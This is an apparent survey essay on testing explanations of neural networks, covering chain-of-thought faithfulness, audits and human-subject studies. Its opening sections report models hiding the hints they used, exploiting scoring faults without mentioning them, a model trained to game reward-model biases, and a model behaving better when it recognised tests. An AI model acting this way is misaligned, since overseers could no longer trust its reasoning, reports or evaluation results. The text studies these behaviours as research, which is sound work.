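Current language models often write out readable reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not be a true explanation of the answer, because a model could reach the answer in one way and describe a different way, as Lipton suspected people do.

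In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit faults in how a task was scored. They used the exploits almost every time, but in most test environments they mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

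Written reasoning is incomplete if it only leaves out the hint, but unfaithful if it also presents an invented calculation as the source of the answer. The rate at which reasoning mentions the hint doesn't separate these cases, so someone has to read the reasoning to tell them apart. The test can detect only influences that researchers plant.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models questions such as whether one film came out before another, then swapped the films and asked again. Some models consistently answered "yes" both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. In 2025 they reported that the rate of this unfaithful reasoning was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude's low rate is compatible with the finding that the same model mentioned only a quarter of the hints,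 because a model may seldom contradict itself and still omit a hint that it used.

Written reasoning is probably more reliable when the model needs it to reach an answer. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it may have to write out its steps if a hint takes several to decode. The evaluation organisation METR found in 2025 that when models used these harder hints, their written reasoning nearly always showed it. Written reasoning is therefore useful for catching complicated plans, even if it is a poor record of simple influences.

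### Finding planted and unknown faults

An audit tests an explanation by checking whether it helps someone find a real fault. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to try to get high ratings by exploiting supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was that recipes scored higher if they included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know about this tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and autoencoder features were among the tools they used. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed.

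The fault was planted, so this test had a known right answer, which most tests of explanations lack. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed. And a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a fault in their data that nobody had planted. They used autoencoder features to inspect the data for a comparison of probes, and noticed that the harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets. The researchers corrected the data before comparing the probes, which also helped the ordinary probes. They think they could have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time. An incomplete list of features is good enough for finding such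 faults, because anyone can check a suspected fault directly in the data.

Developers have also begun to use such methods in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. The researchers suppressed activity associated with recognising a test, and in some scenarios the model then misbehaved more often, which is evidence that recognising tests had improved its results. Changing a model's activity can also disrupt it generally, so a test like this needs a comparison in which researchers suppress unrelated activity. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), simple steering was more effective in this work than more complex methods.

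## Experiments with people who are given explanations of networks

The researchers whose audit found a planted fault had good tools and plenty of time. Most people who receive an explanation of a network have neither, and even a true explanation may not help them. Several groups have therefore measured what people could do after receiving explanations, as others had done with trees.

In experiments with decision trees, people can look at the whole model while classifying a new case. An explanation of a network, however, usually covers one past answer, and showing it during the test may give that answer away. People in these experiments therefore have to learn something from old cases and apply it to new ones.

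### Predicting the network's answer

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) trained networks to judge whether a film review was positive and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students with some training in computing or statistics took part. In one test, they saw 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. The network was wrong on half of the cases, so students could not predict its answers just by working out the right ones. In the other test, they saw a case with the network's answer and predicted its answer after some words or values were changed, first without an explanation and then with one.

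The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a small weighted sum to the network's behaviour near one case. Anchor gives a few conditions under which the network's answer would very probably stay the same. A third method shows edits that would flip the answer, a fourth shows a similar example, and the last combines the other four.

Before they saw any explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of the answers about reviews and 71% of those about incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. The similar examples raised accuracy on changed cases by nearly 10 points, from 63%. None of the other 18 comparisons showed a clear effect, and with 20 comparisons we would expect about one to look significant by chance. But most of the estimates were uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a method that raised accuracy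 by 5 points.

In one of the failures, the network had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. In the changed review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were different. Anchor's condition no longer applied, so the explanation gave the students no reason to expect either answer. A sufficient set has the same limitation, since its guarantee ends when one of its facts changes.

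The online workers who read trees were right 77% of the time, both on the original case and after one value had changed. They only had to follow a model that they could see, so the comparison isn't like for like, but being able to follow the model is the main advantage of having a tree.

### Pictures that show where to look

Highlighting influential pixels worked better in a larger experiment, though only on some tasks. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gathered data from 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images shown with a network's answers and the influential pixels highlighted, then predicted its answers to seven new images without highlighting. Some participants instead saw no highlighting at all, and others saw highlighting from a program that had no access to the network.

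The first network told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass, rather than by the animal. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third often confused two species of fox. These are some of the results from the last of the three rounds:

| Highlighting | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
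| Unrelated to the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| GradCAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

People who can predict the output of a network that relies on snow have presumably noticed that it does, so the wolf and husky result is good evidence that an explanation can help ordinary people find a fault. In the apartment experiments, seeing a model's weights did not help people notice that it overpriced bathrooms. But those participants were also pricing apartments, while participants in the wolf experiment only had to work out how the network behaved.

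No method helped on the fox task. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because the pictures show which parts of an image the network uses, but not what about those parts it relies on. If the ears are highlighted on both species, a reader still doesn't know whether their shape or colour matters. The pictures also helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. But there were only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.

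The researchers also checked whether more faithful pictures were more useful to people. They measured faithfulness in a common way, by removing the highlighted pixels and recording how far the network's score fell. Pictures that did well on this measure were, if anything, slightly less useful. Whether a picture helps people therefore has to be tested with people, even if the picture scores well for faithfulness.

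### Guessing what activates a unit

Other explanations concern a single unit, and a reader who understands a unit should be able to predict what activates it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people could do this, with more than 1,900 online participants and 767 units from nine image networks. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it more.

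When the reference images were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with images that a program had generated to activate the unit.

The networks ranged from 6.8 million weights to 89 million, and their training sets from 1 million images to 400 million. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. There was some reason to hope that larger networks would help, because they have more units and might not need to represent several features with one. But none of the networks was easier to interpret than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), in which researchers had found the unit for cats and cars, and the two newest designs were harder to interpret.

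People reached 80% accuracy only when they had the easy choice between the photographs that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When the researchers used less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activity, accuracy fell sharply, and with generated reference images it fell almost to the level of guessing. People had learned to recognise the extremes without learning how the unit responded to other images. The less extreme photographs were still strong examples, since only about 10,000 photographs in a collection of a million lie above the 99th percentile.

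These networks are small by current standards, and the experiment did not cover features from sparse autoencoders. Its method would still be a good test of Cammarata's recent claim that most units have one main meaning. If "V shapes" is the right description of the unit that responds to cats and cars, people who know it should be able to rank ordinary images as well as extreme ones.

### Predicting what a language model will answer

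Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict the answers of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer and predicted its answer to a related question. They then saw the model's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

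The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract describes a consistent improvement, a stronger claim than these figures support. Some of the extra confidence may also have come from seeing the questions a second time.

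Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. But they could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

Because volunteers are expensive, many researchers use AI models as readers instead. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first model's behavior and measures how much explanations help it. But explanations may not affect people the way they affect AI readers. In the tests by Hong and Roth, explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. An AI judge made the same yes-or-no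 prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that training models to explain themselves helped weak AI readers but misled strong ones, because the trained models often made confident, specific, but false claims about what would change their answers.

The reasoning that models write before they answer is also hard to interpret. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered 50 questions about such texts. For each question, they chose which of four steps, if removed, would make the model write a different later step. The paper found that people see a chain of reasons in the text that isn't the one that produced it.

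Some studies only ask people to rate explanations. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the original reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1 as less interpretable than three alternatives, including summaries of it. In *R2IF* (2026), eight people judged reasoning on five tasks each, and the paper's own method scored 4.85 for predictability, while the alternatives scored below 3. Such ratings are weak evidence of understanding. In the experiment by Hase and Bansal, people who rated an explanation highly were not clearly more likely to predict the network's output correctly. The combined explanations were among the best rated, but they did not clearly improve people's predictions. Readers of trees were better judges, at least of difficulty, since the questions they rated as harder also took them longer.

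### Decisions and confidence

Explanations that show when to trust a network may also be useful to someone who never needs to predict its output. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) with ten clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without help, then with a network's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the network had matched to the new one.

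| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The estimate clearly helped the clinicians. The explanation raised their confidence slightly but had no significant effect on their errors, their trust in the network or how closely they followed it. With only ten clinicians, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than without them. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who they would be.

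The network's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. The same was true of people who used the apartment model, and they did not use it any better when they could see how it worked. For decisions, then, neither a readable model nor an explained network has shown a clear advantage over the model's answer alone. (The apartment model was a weighted sum, and a small tree might do better.)

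*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. A source lets someone check an answer without understanding the model, which may be more useful to them than an account of how the model works.

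### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It combines a network with a search program that looks ahead through possible moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in its network that chess players don't have. They then tried to teach some of these to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

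They defined a concept as a pattern in one layer's activity. In any position, the search program prefers one line of play to the others. Let z⁺ₜ be the layer's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activity after t moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for the pattern v that minimises

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

leaving aside the useless solution in which every entry of v is 0. The condition requires the pattern to be at least as strong along the preferred line at every step, and the minimum keeps the number of units small. Suppose two units have the values 0.6 and 0.9 on the preferred line and 0.8 and 0.3 on the worse one. The second unit is enough to separate the lines, so the pattern can leave out the first. When the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

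The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

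A second filter kept a concept only if the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on games between people. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original concepts, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

Each grandmaster was given puzzles on three or four concepts, which were different for each player, but the grandmasters were not told what the concepts were. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

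| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster's score on the concept behind this puzzle rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

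All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The article gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because these counts imply at least 0.32 however the gains were distributed. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

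Other causes are harder to rule out because the study had no comparison group. The grandmasters might have improved after any practice, or after studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The researchers checked the second possibility for the student program but not for the players, so we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just learned to look for quiet, unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that grandmasters already search for moves that aren't obvious. They call the study a proof of concept.

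If the players learned the concepts, they learned them from examples. The researchers' description of the concept behind the bishop puzzle is vague, and they say it may not fully capture the idea. Nobody could apply Michie's "ultra-strong" standard, because the players had no rule to study. With Shapiro's chess trees, players could read the complete rule, but nobody measured whether they played better after reading it.

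### What a decisive study would measure

None of these experiments compares a tree with an explained network on the same task and with the same kind of reader. A decisive study would need a tree and a network of about equal accuracy, and readers who know the subject, such as doctors or loan officers. It would randomly assign the readers to four groups. The first would see only a model's answers, the second would also have the tree, the third would have the network with its explanations, and the fourth would have the network with false explanations that sound just as good. If the fourth group became as confident as the third, the confidence would have little to do with understanding.

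Readers would predict the model's answers to ordinary cases, striking cases, and cases with one fact changed. They would also look for a fault the researchers had planted and make decisions with known right answers. Each task needs its own score, and readers should state how confident they are in each answer. If they are right 65% of the time when they feel 90% sure, the explanation has done some harm even if it also raised their accuracy. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with part of this design, in which people check and correct a language model's answers and the researchers measure the participants' impressions and performance.

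The study would also need about 1,400 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70%, and more if each person gives many answers. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 answers for each method on each kind of data.

The AlphaZero study lacked a comparison group of players who studied the same number of AlphaZero's moves in random positions and then solved the same final puzzles. There are too few world champions for a large trial of this kind. Strong club players could be recruited instead, but Schut and colleagues suspect that only the very best players can learn these concepts from examples alone.
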